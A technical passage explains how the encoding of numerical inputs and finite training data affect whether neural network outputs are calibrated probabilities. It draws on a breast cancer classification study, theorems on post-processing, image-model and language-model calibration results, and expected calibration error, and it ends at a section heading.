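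Binary digits are the most compact code and the hardest to learn from. If the eight intervals are numbered from 0 to 7, intervals 3 and 4 are neighbours, but their codes, 011 and 100, differ in every digit. *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* (2026) calls such a jump a cliff, and the neutron numbers 127 and 128 were an earlier example. A Gray code reorders the patterns so that neighbours always differ in one digit. But distant values can then have similar codes too. With 256 values, 0 becomes 00000000 and 255 becomes 10000000, which differ only in the first digit. A thermometer code for the same 256 values avoids both problems, but it takes 255 bits.

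One advantage of digits is that a second-order HOPP can use them to represent the squared term that the continuous HOPP lacks. The measurement, rounded to its interval, is a weighted sum of its digits, so log-odds that are linear in it need only first-order terms, with weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The square of the rounded measurement expands into the digits and the products of pairs of digits. Log-odds with a more complicated shape, such as a cubic curve or a peak at interval 5 alone, also need the product of all three digits.

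The difficulty grows with the number of measurements. For thirty measurements, an arbitrary posterior requires products of up to 30 bits, one from each measurement, with the threshold and one-hot codes, and up to 90 bits with three binary digits per measurement. Using eight intervals per measurement instead of one threshold raises the number of possible combinations from 1.07 billion to about 10²⁷. A finer code loses less information but leaves a larger share of the combinations unseen, so the network depends even more on the high-order products being unimportant.

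### Evidence from other data

Experiments on other data show both sides of this trade-off. In *Function Basis Encoding of Numerical Features in Factorization Machines* (2023), Shtoff, Abboud and colleagues studied a family of second-order models used to recommend content and advertisements. Like the HOPP, these models can only respond linearly to a raw number, so engineers usually give them one-hot intervals. Shtoff and colleagues created 25,000 artificial training cases with known click probabilities. The cross-entropy on new cases was 0.3474 with 5 intervals, 0.3442 with 12 and 0.3478 with 120.

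The numerical input in that test took only the 41 whole values from 0 to 40, so 120 even intervals gave each value its own code. This finest code lost no information but still did worst, because each interval had too few cases. Smooth curves called cubic splines, defined on six intervals, did best at 0.3432.

The largest recent comparison is by Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues (2026), in *From Uniform to Learned Knots*, who trained 5,250 networks on 25 datasets with 14 ways of preparing numerical inputs. For classification, piecewise-linear coding ranked first. It resembles a thermometer code whose entries fill gradually: each is 0 below its interval, 1 above it, and a fraction within it. Plain rescaled numbers ranked near the bottom. The differences were modest, however. In a transformer, the average AUC was 0.933 with piecewise-linear coding and 0.926 with standardised numbers. (AUC is the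 chance that a random case from a class gets a higher output for that class than a random case from outside it.)

Spreading a number over several inputs therefore helps even networks with hidden layers, which could in principle learn the curves themselves. But none of the 14 methods, including the best one, used a binary code. Because AUC depends only on the ranking of the outputs, the study also doesn't show which code brings them closest to the posterior.

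Medical statisticians have long warned against cutting measurements into groups. Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, fitted models of ten-year disease risk to patient records from England and tested them on records from Scotland. Their models were regressions for the time until an event, and their main measure was the c-index, which plays the same role as AUC. These are the results with 2,000 events in each training sample:

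| Treatment of age and other measurements | Hip fracture | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number, straight line | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Five groups | 0.875 | 0.806 |
| Split at the median | 0.786 | 0.760 |

Splitting at the median reduced performance, and using five groups instead recovered most of the loss. Choosing the threshold by its statistical association with the outcome did slightly worse than the median for hip fracture (c-index 0.772) and slightly better for cardiovascular disease (0.774). With only 25 events, this method gave a c-index for hip fracture of 0.857 on the training data but 0.763 on the Scottish data. For cardiovascular disease, the models with smooth curves were the best calibrated, ahead of those with straight lines or groups.

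Collins and colleagues conclude that nobody should categorise continuous measurements in such models. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion, since raw numbers did so well here partly because the effects were close to straight lines. They acknowledge that curved models would gain more over straight ones if the effects were strongly curved. Several thresholds could then beat a raw number too.

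One threshold is sometimes enough. *BEP* (2025), which presents a way to train networks made entirely of binary values, compares codes on five sets of time series. Thermometer coding clearly beat a single median threshold on these, but the median was sufficient for images. *CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used rule-based models to reproduce the hidden units of a network trained on photographs of house numbers. A one-bit median split worked best there, with 87.5% agreement. Perhaps single pixels matter less because their neighbours carry much of the same information.

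The comparison in *CRISP* was not quite even, though. As Chan and colleagues point out, the last bit of their thermometer code is always 0, so their two-bit version contains only one threshold. When building such a code, it is worth checking for bits that never change, since they add inputs without adding information.

Binary digits suit a different kind of problem, continuing a repeating pattern beyond the training range. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a wave over the range 0 to 0.7 and tested whether it could continue the wave to 1. With binary digits as inputs, it succeeded for waves of 24 cycles but did much worse with 17. With the plain number as input, it couldn't fit even the training range. Each digit switches on and off at regular intervals as the number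 rises, which may explain why the code suits repeating patterns, although Powell and colleagues propose no mechanism. They stress that every digit must take both values in training.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) likewise gives language models the binary digits of numbers, because arithmetic methods work on digits. The risk of cancer is unlikely to rise and fall at regular intervals as a nucleus grows, so neither result is a reason to use binary digits for the Wisconsin data.

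### How Cowsik and Clark ran the breast cancer study

The data describe biopsies from 569 patients. Image software measured ten features of the cell nuclei in each biopsy, including radius, texture, area and the depth of dents in the outline. The inputs are the mean, the standard deviation and the largest value of each feature, or 30 numbers per patient.

Cowsik and Clark trained each HOPP in two rounds:

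1. They gave 500 weights random starting values between −1.5 and 1.5 and set all the others to zero.
2. They passed through the training patients 500 times, in a new random order each time.
3. They kept only the weights of largest magnitude, up to a limit that was usually between 10 and 50.
4. They trained the surviving weights for another 500 passes.

For each design, they repeated this on 300 random splits of the data, training on 90% of patients and testing on 10%, and averaged the results. The update rule they print is the cross-entropy rule discussed earlier, not the squared-error rule.

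| Inputs | Highest order | Weight limit | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 measurements | 3 | 30 | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| All 30 measurements | 1 | 50 | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Ten means | 2 | 20 | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Ten largest values | 1 | 30 | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Mean texture, largest area, largest smoothness | 1 | 80 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Mean texture, area and concave points | 2 | 10 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
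| All 30 measurements, 4 bits each | 2 | 120 | 94.4% | 100% |
| All 30 measurements as single bits | 1 | None | 94.5% | 100% |

The best test accuracy in the study was 97.7%, from the ten largest values. Products of measurements helped little in any experiment. With all 30 measurements and a limit of 30 weights, the first-order network reached 96.6%, compared with 95.7% when terms up to third order were allowed. Cowsik and Clark call the HOPP "overkill" for this problem, in which a weighted sum of the measurements almost separates the two classes.

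Each test set held only about 57 patients, so one patient accounted for 1.8 percentage points. The reported standard deviations, mostly between 2 and 3 points, are about what chance alone would produce in test sets of that size. Averaging over 300 splits removes much of this noise, but every split draws on the same 569 patients, and the gap between 97.3% and 94.5% corresponds to about 16 of them.

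The figures reported as specificity are probably the detection rates for cancer. These would normally be called sensitivity, the share of positive cases that a test identifies, with "positive" meaning malignant. But the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent only if about 63% of cases are positive, and 63% of the Wisconsin tumours are benign, so "positive" probably means benign here. On that reading, the network with ten largest values detected 96.6% of malignant tumours and the networks with bits detected about 91%.

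Another inconsistency is in an experiment that repeated the work on the ten means with a new pruning rule, which ranked each weight by the nth root of its magnitude, where n is its interaction order. This rule doesn't change how first-order weights are ranked, yet the first-order accuracy rose from 93.7% to 97.3%. The new figure almost equals the result for all 30 measurements, so the experiment may have used all 30. Readers shouldn't rely much on small differences between rows of the table.

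### What the networks with bits suggest

In the final experiment, Cowsik and Clark replaced each measurement with a few bits. They mention trials with 1, 2 and 3 bits per measurement, but the best result they report is for 4. They don't specify the code or its thresholds. The phrase "approximated by a B-bit input" suggests binary digits, which the group had used for nuclei.

Cowsik and Clark consider this experiment especially important because it was the only one that met the theorem's condition on the inputs. They write that the only departures from optimal Bayesian performance come from leaving out high-order products and from the training algorithm. This overlooks the effects of rounding and of a finite training set. The optimum in question is the posterior given the bits, so it doesn't reflect information that rounding removed before training. And because the training set is finite,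 even an algorithm that found the lowest possible training loss could miss the posterior.

The networks were slightly less accurate with the coding that satisfied the theorem than with the raw measurements, classifying about 94.5% of test patients correctly compared with 97.3%. A limit on what the network could represent probably didn't cause the difference. If the code was binary digits, a first-order HOPP on four digits could copy the successful first-order HOPP on raw measurements, except for rounding to 16 levels. The more likely causes are this rounding or overfitting, and the networks' perfect accuracy on the training patients suggests overfitting.

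Binary inputs may not be the cause of this. The four-bit networks kept up to 120 weights, while the best ones on raw measurements kept 50 or fewer, and more weights make a perfect fit easier. The single-bit result is harder to explain if each measurement became just one bit, because 31 weights then fitted every training patient, while 31 weights on the much richer raw measurements got 1.3% of them wrong. The networks may instead have received all the bits of a longer code, each as a separate first-order input.

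Perfect training accuracy also casts doubt on the probabilities. When a network classifies every training case correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss further, which drives the outputs towards 0 and 1. If the network gave 0.99 to its preferred class for every test patient, its outputs would imply an error rate of 1%, but the actual rate was about 5.5%. So the networks that met the theorem's condition were probably overconfident, and perhaps more so than those trained on raw measurements. This is an inference, because Cowsik and Clark never compare the outputs with observed frequencies.

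Cowsik and Clark do plot how often each output occurred, for a typical network trained on all 30 features. Nearly all the outputs lie close to 0 or 1. They take this as a sign that the measurements are more than enough for a diagnosis, and suggest that the few patients with outputs in between may have a disease that is "not completely expressed". Overfitting would produce the same pattern. The plot also covers the whole data set, so if this network had the usual split, nine in ten of the patients shown were in its training data.

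Comparing the average cross-entropy on held-out patients over the 300 splits would have shown which of the two kinds of input gave the better probabilities, because cross-entropy rises both when a code discards information and when a network is overconfident. Accuracy can't show this. In the sign bit example, it stayed at 84.1% even though the code discarded almost a quarter of the information about the class.

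## What finite training data does to the probabilities

A network with a proper loss, suitable inputs and enough flexibility to represent the posterior can still miss it, because training lowers the loss on a sample, and the weights that do best on the sample are not the ones that do best in the population. Small samples usually make the network overconfident, so that fewer than 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 belong to the predicted class.

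### Separable training cases

Take again the two equally common normal classes with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1. The log-odds of the upper class are 2x, so a network that computes the log-odds as wx matches the posterior exactly at w = 2. Suppose the training set has only four patients: two from the lower class, at −1.5 and −0.5, and two from the upper class, at 0.5 and 1.5. Statisticians call such a sample separable, because a threshold at zero puts every patient on the correct side. The average cross-entropy on the four patients is

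$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{-w/2}\right)+\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{-3w/2}\right)$$

Every increase in w lowers this, so there is no best weight.

| Weight w | Loss on the four patients | Expected loss on new patients | Output at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.181 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 1.69 | 0.99995 |

The network in each row classifies 84.1% of new patients correctly, so the errors in its probabilities don't show up in its accuracy. By w = 10 the probabilities are worse than an output of 0.5 for everyone, which would give a loss of only 0.69.

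Gradient descent never makes the weight infinite. The slope of the training loss at w = 10 is about a sixtieth of its slope at w = 2, so the weight grows more and more slowly, and the final outputs depend on when the developer stops training. A penalty on large weights gives the loss a minimum at a finite weight, but that weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and nothing in the four patients' data singles out w = 2.

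With one input, a sample from overlapping classes is separable only by chance, but with many inputs separable samples are common. A weighted sum of 30 measurements plus a constant has 31 adjustable numbers, so unless the measurements are linearly dependent, it can separate any 31 patients, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. The HOPP's products make separation easier still. With 30 bits and every product, any sample is separable as long as no two patients with the same pattern have different labels. The terms that guarantee an exact match with Bayes' rule therefore also let the weights grow without limit. The same was true of Cowsik and Clark's networks with bits as inputs, which classified every training patient correctly.

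### Overconfidence when the model is correct

Overconfidence doesn't require separability, which is an extreme case. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression under favorable conditions. The labels come from a logistic model, the fitted model has the same form, and the n training cases far outnumber the weights. The d inputs are independent standard normal variables, and there is no penalty on the weights.

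They proved that if d and n grow together, with d/n held at a small constant, every output p between 0.5 and 1 is too high. The excess is roughly $C_p\,d/n$, where $C_p$ is positive and depends on p and the size of the true weights.

Two errors in the fitted weights $\hat w$ combine to produce this. The weights are too large overall, and they point in a slightly wrong direction, because they have picked up accidental patterns in the sample. If θ is the angle between $\hat w$ and the true weights $w_*$, the true frequency of the class among cases with output p is

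$$E\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_*\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\lVert w_*\rVert\sin\theta\;Z\right)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function and Z is a standard normal variable. The factor in front of the log-odds is below 1, so it pulls the true frequency towards one half. The term in Z appears because cases with the same output have different true log-odds, and averaging over them pulls the frequency a little further.

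If the true weights have a total length of 1, these formulas imply that an output of 0.90 corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.89 with 100 training cases per input, and a little under 0.80 with ten. Simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 cases agreed closely with the theory.

Textbook theory does not predict this bias, because it assumes the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample grows. Under that assumption, the error is equally likely to be positive or negative and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The ratio of cases to weights determines which theory applies. Cowsik and Clark trained on about 512 patients at a time, or 17 for each of the 30 measurements. If they had kept every product of two measurements, they would have had about one patient per weight.

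The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence when they fitted softmax regression to 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, using the 3,072 pixel values as inputs. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities, which guarantees that the model has the right form, and refitted the model to them. The new fit was even more overconfident than the one to the real labels.

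Overconfidence is not inevitable. If a specially designed curve replaces the logistic function, outputs between 0.50 and 0.51 are slightly too low. A penalty on large weights generally reduces overconfidence, although the penalty strength that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy.

### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

In the four-patient example, dividing the score by five repairs the overconfident network at w = 10. This restores the correct weight and lowers the expected loss on new patients from 0.87 to 0.36. Błasiok and colleagues proved that every miscalibrated network has a repair of this kind.

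In a two-class problem, let f(x) be the output for class 1. For a strictly proper loss, f is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function κ lowers the expected loss when κ(f(x)) replaces f(x).

To prove this, let m(v) be the proportion of cases with output v that are in class 1. An adjustment must give all these cases the same new output, and because the loss is strictly proper, their average loss is lowest only when that output is m(v). If the network is calibrated, m(v) already equals v, so no adjustment lowers the loss. If it isn't, m(v) differs from v for outputs that occur with positive probability, and replacing those outputs with m(v) lowers the loss.

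This version allows adjustments that jump about wildly, and no real network could be expected to have exhausted all of those. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict the adjustment to $\kappa(v)=v+\eta(v)$, where η changes no faster than v does and κ(v) stays between 0 and 1. With y as the 0/1 label, the post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can save in squared error:

$$\mathrm{pGap}(f)=E[(y-f)^2]-\inf_{\kappa}E[(y-\kappa(f))^2]$$

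The smooth calibration error measures how strongly the network's errors are related to its outputs:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}E[(y-f)\,\eta(f)]$$

Here η takes values between −1 and 1 and again changes no faster than its argument. This error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated network. The theorem says that

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\le\mathrm{pGap}(f)\le2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

For instance, if a network outputs 0.9 for every input and 80% of the inputs belong to the class, the smooth calibration error is 0.1. Lowering every output by 0.1 reduces the mean squared error by 0.01, which is the square of the calibration error.

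Both inequalities come from expanding the square. Adding η to the outputs reduces the expected squared error by $2E[(y-f)\eta]-E[\eta^2]$, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other inequality, if s is the smooth calibration error and η attains it, adding sη reduces the expected squared error by at least $2s^2-s^2=s^2$. A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy, with the adjustment applied to the log-odds instead of the output.

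The theorem requires much less than the lowest possible loss. A network's outputs can be far from the posterior probabilities even when adjusting the network would not lower the loss. For example, when two normal classes differ only in spread, the HOPP returns 0.5 for every input.

It also suggests why large networks trained on ample data tend to be calibrated. Logistic regression stayed miscalibrated on the overlapping uniform classes, but a deep network is flexible enough to adjust its own output, so further training should find any adjustment that would lower the loss. However, training only finds adjustments that lower the training loss, while calibration depends on the expected loss in the population. The two losses diverge when a network fits a small dataset perfectly, as it did with the four patients, and nearly coincide when the data are so plentiful that the network sees most examples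 only once.

Błasiok and colleagues present this as a plausible explanation, because nobody has proved that gradient descent finds every easy gain. They prove a version of it for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If no adjustment adds more than one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error of the result is at most $\sqrt\lambda$.

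Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider the network with the lowest expected squared error among all networks of n nodes. They prove that, except at a limited number of sizes n, it is nearly calibrated even within large groups that a smaller network of k nodes could pick out. If it were miscalibrated within such a group, adding roughly k nodes would lower the loss noticeably. The lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. For k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptions. The theorem covers what networks can represent, but doesn't establish how much data they need or whether ordinary training finds the best one.

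### Image networks from 2005 to 2026

Measurements fit this account fairly well, at least until recently. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found small networks well calibrated. In 2017 Guo and co-workers found much larger image networks poorly calibrated. For example, a wide residual network tested on CIFAR-100 gave its predicted class an average probability of 87% but was right only 72% of the time. Making networks deeper or wider increased the overconfidence even when it improved accuracy. In 2021 Minderer and co-workers reported good calibration in newer designs such as vision transformers.

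Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to data. The 2017 networks fitted small training sets perfectly, while their successors learned from far larger ones. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) supports this by measuring calibration on the training cases as well as on new ones. Networks were calibrated on their own training data whether or not they had more weights than cases, so the miscalibration arises when they are applied to new data. Similarly, in the four-patient example at w = 10, the outputs are close to 1 and all four predictions are right. Calibration on the training set is therefore no evidence that the outputs can be read as posterior probabilities.

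Researchers still study overconfidence in networks trained from scratch on small image sets. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) tests a new way of correcting it, using a 101-layer residual network on images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Recent measurements of networks with large-scale pretraining often show underconfidence instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability of the predicted class and the accuracy. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, because its probabilities were too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an error of only 0.038. Dividing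 all class scores by a single fitted constant reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration came from the scale of its scores.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but don't settle on one. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, would produce about the right amount. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the formula given earlier lowers an average probability of 0.862 to 0.776, a gap of 0.086. If label smoothing was the cause, the underconfidence came from the training target and has little to do with the amount of data.

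On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, accuracy fell for every model, as it usually does on shifted data, but confidence fell less. This made the older models more overconfident and raised their calibration error by 0.016 to 0.051, but it cancelled part of the newer models' underconfidence and lowered their error by 0.022 to 0.037. A model can thus have a low calibration error on shifted data because its original underconfidence offsets the overconfidence added by the shift.

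None of these findings fully held for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to about 109,000 retinal scans, the more accurate models were again better calibrated. The convolutional designs, including ConvNeXt, did best. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found mild underconfidence on brain scans in both a vision transformer and a residual network, with errors of about 0.07. Both are older designs, so underconfidence isn't limited to the new ones.

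Six models are also too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet models and found that training on the larger ImageNet-21k collection improved both accuracy and calibration, for convolutional networks and transformers, as expected from the argument about ample data. Self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled images, improved most of the measured qualities when the whole network was then fine-tuned, but it did not improve calibration.

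How someone adapts a model can matter more than how it was first trained. CLIP, which matches images to captions, can classify photographs into classes it wasn't trained on. On four variants of ImageNet, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.050 for CLIP used this way. Three methods that adapt the model to unlabelled test images, and so have no labels with which to penalise confident mistakes, raised its accuracy from 57% to between 59% and 63%, but raised the calibration error to between 0.11 and 0.28. In a related experiment, several such methods also made the outputs more concentrated on one class.

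According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning the text prompts that describe the classes makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. CLIP's probabilities also depend on the scale of its similarity scores. The raw scores all lie between −1 and 1, and according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), putting them straight into softmax gives nearly uniform probabilities. If one caption has a similarity of 0.30 and another 0.20, the first gets only about 1.1 times the probability of the second.

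### Language models before and after post-training

A language model is a softmax classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Its input is the preceding text, with each token represented by a one-hot vector, so the inputs are binary and the HOPP theorem applies in principle, but it is of no practical help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten positions can hold 10⁵⁰ different texts. Products of just two inputs from different positions would need about 450 billion weights for each possible next token. Nearly every text given to the model is new, so its probabilities depend on how the model generalises from its training data.

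Pretraining favours calibration because it uses cross-entropy loss, a very large network and vast amounts of text. The best evidence that it produces calibrated models comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models, which have had only pretraining, this confidence was close to the observed accuracy in nearly all the tests where the model answered directly. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

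Their explanation extends the local-optimality theorem. Suppose answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the most common answer would then lower the loss, so pretraining should already have made that change. But it can only do so if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it requires a long calculation. Base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were indeed badly underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the sample.

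Developers then post-train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which usually worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect on six models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and calculated the calibration error over the probabilities of all four options.

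| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every case, so the test scores alone would have suggested an improvement. The middle column shows that post-training itself causes most of the damage, but the chat format also has an effect. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models how likely an answer was to be correct, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher if the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than if it came from the user.

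The likeliest explanation is the loss. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning instead rewards good answers. If a correct answer earns one point and the model chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

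This is highest at q = 1. A reward for correct answers is not a proper loss, because its optimum puts all the probability on the most likely answer.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument for the main reinforcement learning methods and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested it by training one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B, further on seven tasks. Supervised training with cross-entropy cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The supervised training used examples of the same seven tasks, so the improvement may not extend to others. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were much better calibrated than one that had also gone through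 DPO.

Other proposed causes concern what gets rewarded. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in training favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

Post-training doesn't always ruin calibration. Of the five post-trained models Xie and colleagues initially measured, GLM-4 had calibration errors of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights had errors of 0.154 to 0.357. A developer who wants to use a language model's probabilities has to measure the calibration of the particular version, in the format it will run in.

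The wording of a prompt can also affect the probabilities. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. If a model gives an answer different probabilities under two phrasings with the same meaning, at most one of them can be the probability of the answer given that meaning.

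## Measuring calibration and correcting it

Neither the type of network nor the way it was trained settles whether its outputs are calibrated, so someone has to check with labelled cases. The check has six steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training and that come from the population where the network will work.
2. Decide whether only the predicted class needs a correct probability, or every class does.
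3. Plot observed frequencies against outputs.
4. Calculate an error, along with the range that chance alone could produce.
5. If the error is large enough to matter, fit a correction on some of the held-out cases.
6. Measure again on cases that neither the training nor the correction has used.

The last two steps need separate cases. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) split 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 20,000 for fitting the correction, 5,000 for choosing how to group the outputs, and 25,000 for measuring the error. The result applies only to the population that supplied the cases, because a shift in the class priors can ruin calibration.

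### Top-label, classwise and joint calibration

Perez-Lebel and colleagues define three kinds of calibration for networks with several classes. A network is top-label calibrated if, for example, the prediction is right in 70% of the cases where the predicted class has an output of 0.7. It is classwise calibrated if, for each class, 70% of the cases where that class has an output of 0.7 belong to it, whether or not it is the predicted class. Joint calibration, the strictest kind, requires that among all cases with the same full list of outputs, the proportion in each class equals that class's output.

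Suppose a network distinguishes benign tumours, slow-growing cancers and aggressive cancers, and produces only four lists of outputs, all equally common.

| Output: benign, slow, aggressive | True proportions |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The predicted class is always "benign", and its probability is right in every row, so the network is top-label calibrated. It is also classwise calibrated. The output for aggressive cancer is 0.1 in the first and third rows, where the true proportions are 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. The same is true of the other outputs: each matches the average of the true proportions in the rows where it occurs. But the network isn't jointly calibrated, because every row has the wrong split between the two cancers. A doctor who sees 0.1 for aggressive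 cancer could have a patient with no risk of it or one with twice the stated risk.

With two classes, classwise and joint calibration are the same, but top-label calibration is weaker. Suppose predictions of "malignant" at 0.8 are right 70% of the time, and equally many predictions of "benign" at 0.8 are right 90% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time, so top-label calibration doesn't detect either error.

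If the outputs are posterior probabilities, the network is jointly calibrated, so a failure of any of the three kinds of calibration is evidence against reading them as posteriors. Joint calibration is hard to test because few cases share the same full list of outputs. Even if every output is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists with three classes and 92,378 with ten. Classwise calibration is usually the strictest kind that there is enough data to test. Many papers report only top-label calibration. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which temperature scaling, a correction explained below, did better than a more flexible method on top-label calibration but worse on a per-class measure.

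### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts the held-out cases into bins by output and plots the observed frequency of the class in each bin against the average output. A calibrated network's points lie near the diagonal. Here are made-up results for 200 patients, where the output is the probability of malignancy:

| Bin | Patients | Average output | Observed frequency | Gap |
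|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

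$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar p_m-\bar y_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin m, $\bar p_m$ is their average output and $\bar y_m$ is the observed frequency. For these patients the ECE is (100 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.05 + 0 + 20 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.10)/200 = 0.06. For top-label calibration, $\bar p_m$ is the average output for the predicted class and $\bar y_m$ is the proportion of correct predictions.

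### Errors from chance and from binning

A perfectly calibrated network almost never has an ECE of zero, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the chance gaps add up instead of cancelling.

Even a network whose outputs are all exactly right has an expected ECE above zero, because outcomes vary by chance. Suppose that 569 held-out cases, the number of patients in the Wisconsin data, are split into 15 equal bins of about 38, and that p(1 − p) averages 0.1, where p is the true probability. The gap in a typical bin then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/38}$, or 0.051. The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the expected ECE is about 0.041, or 4 percentage points. It falls to about 1 point with 10,000 cases and rises to more than 10 points with 57, the size of each of Cowsik and Clark's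 test sets.

Using fewer bins reduces this chance error, which grows with the square root of the number of bins, but wide bins can hide real errors. Suppose half the cases in a bin have an output of 0.85 and a true frequency of 0.95, and the other half have an output of 0.95 and a true frequency of 0.85. The average output and the average frequency are then both 0.90, so the measured gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can never increase the measured error and usually lowers it. When they recalibrated an ImageNet network, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but found with finer bins that the real error was at least twice that.

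ECE can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the number of cases and bins. Published values are hard to compare unless their sample sizes and binning are similar. Bins with equal numbers of cases are generally safer than bins of equal width, since none is left nearly empty.

### Better estimates and significance tests

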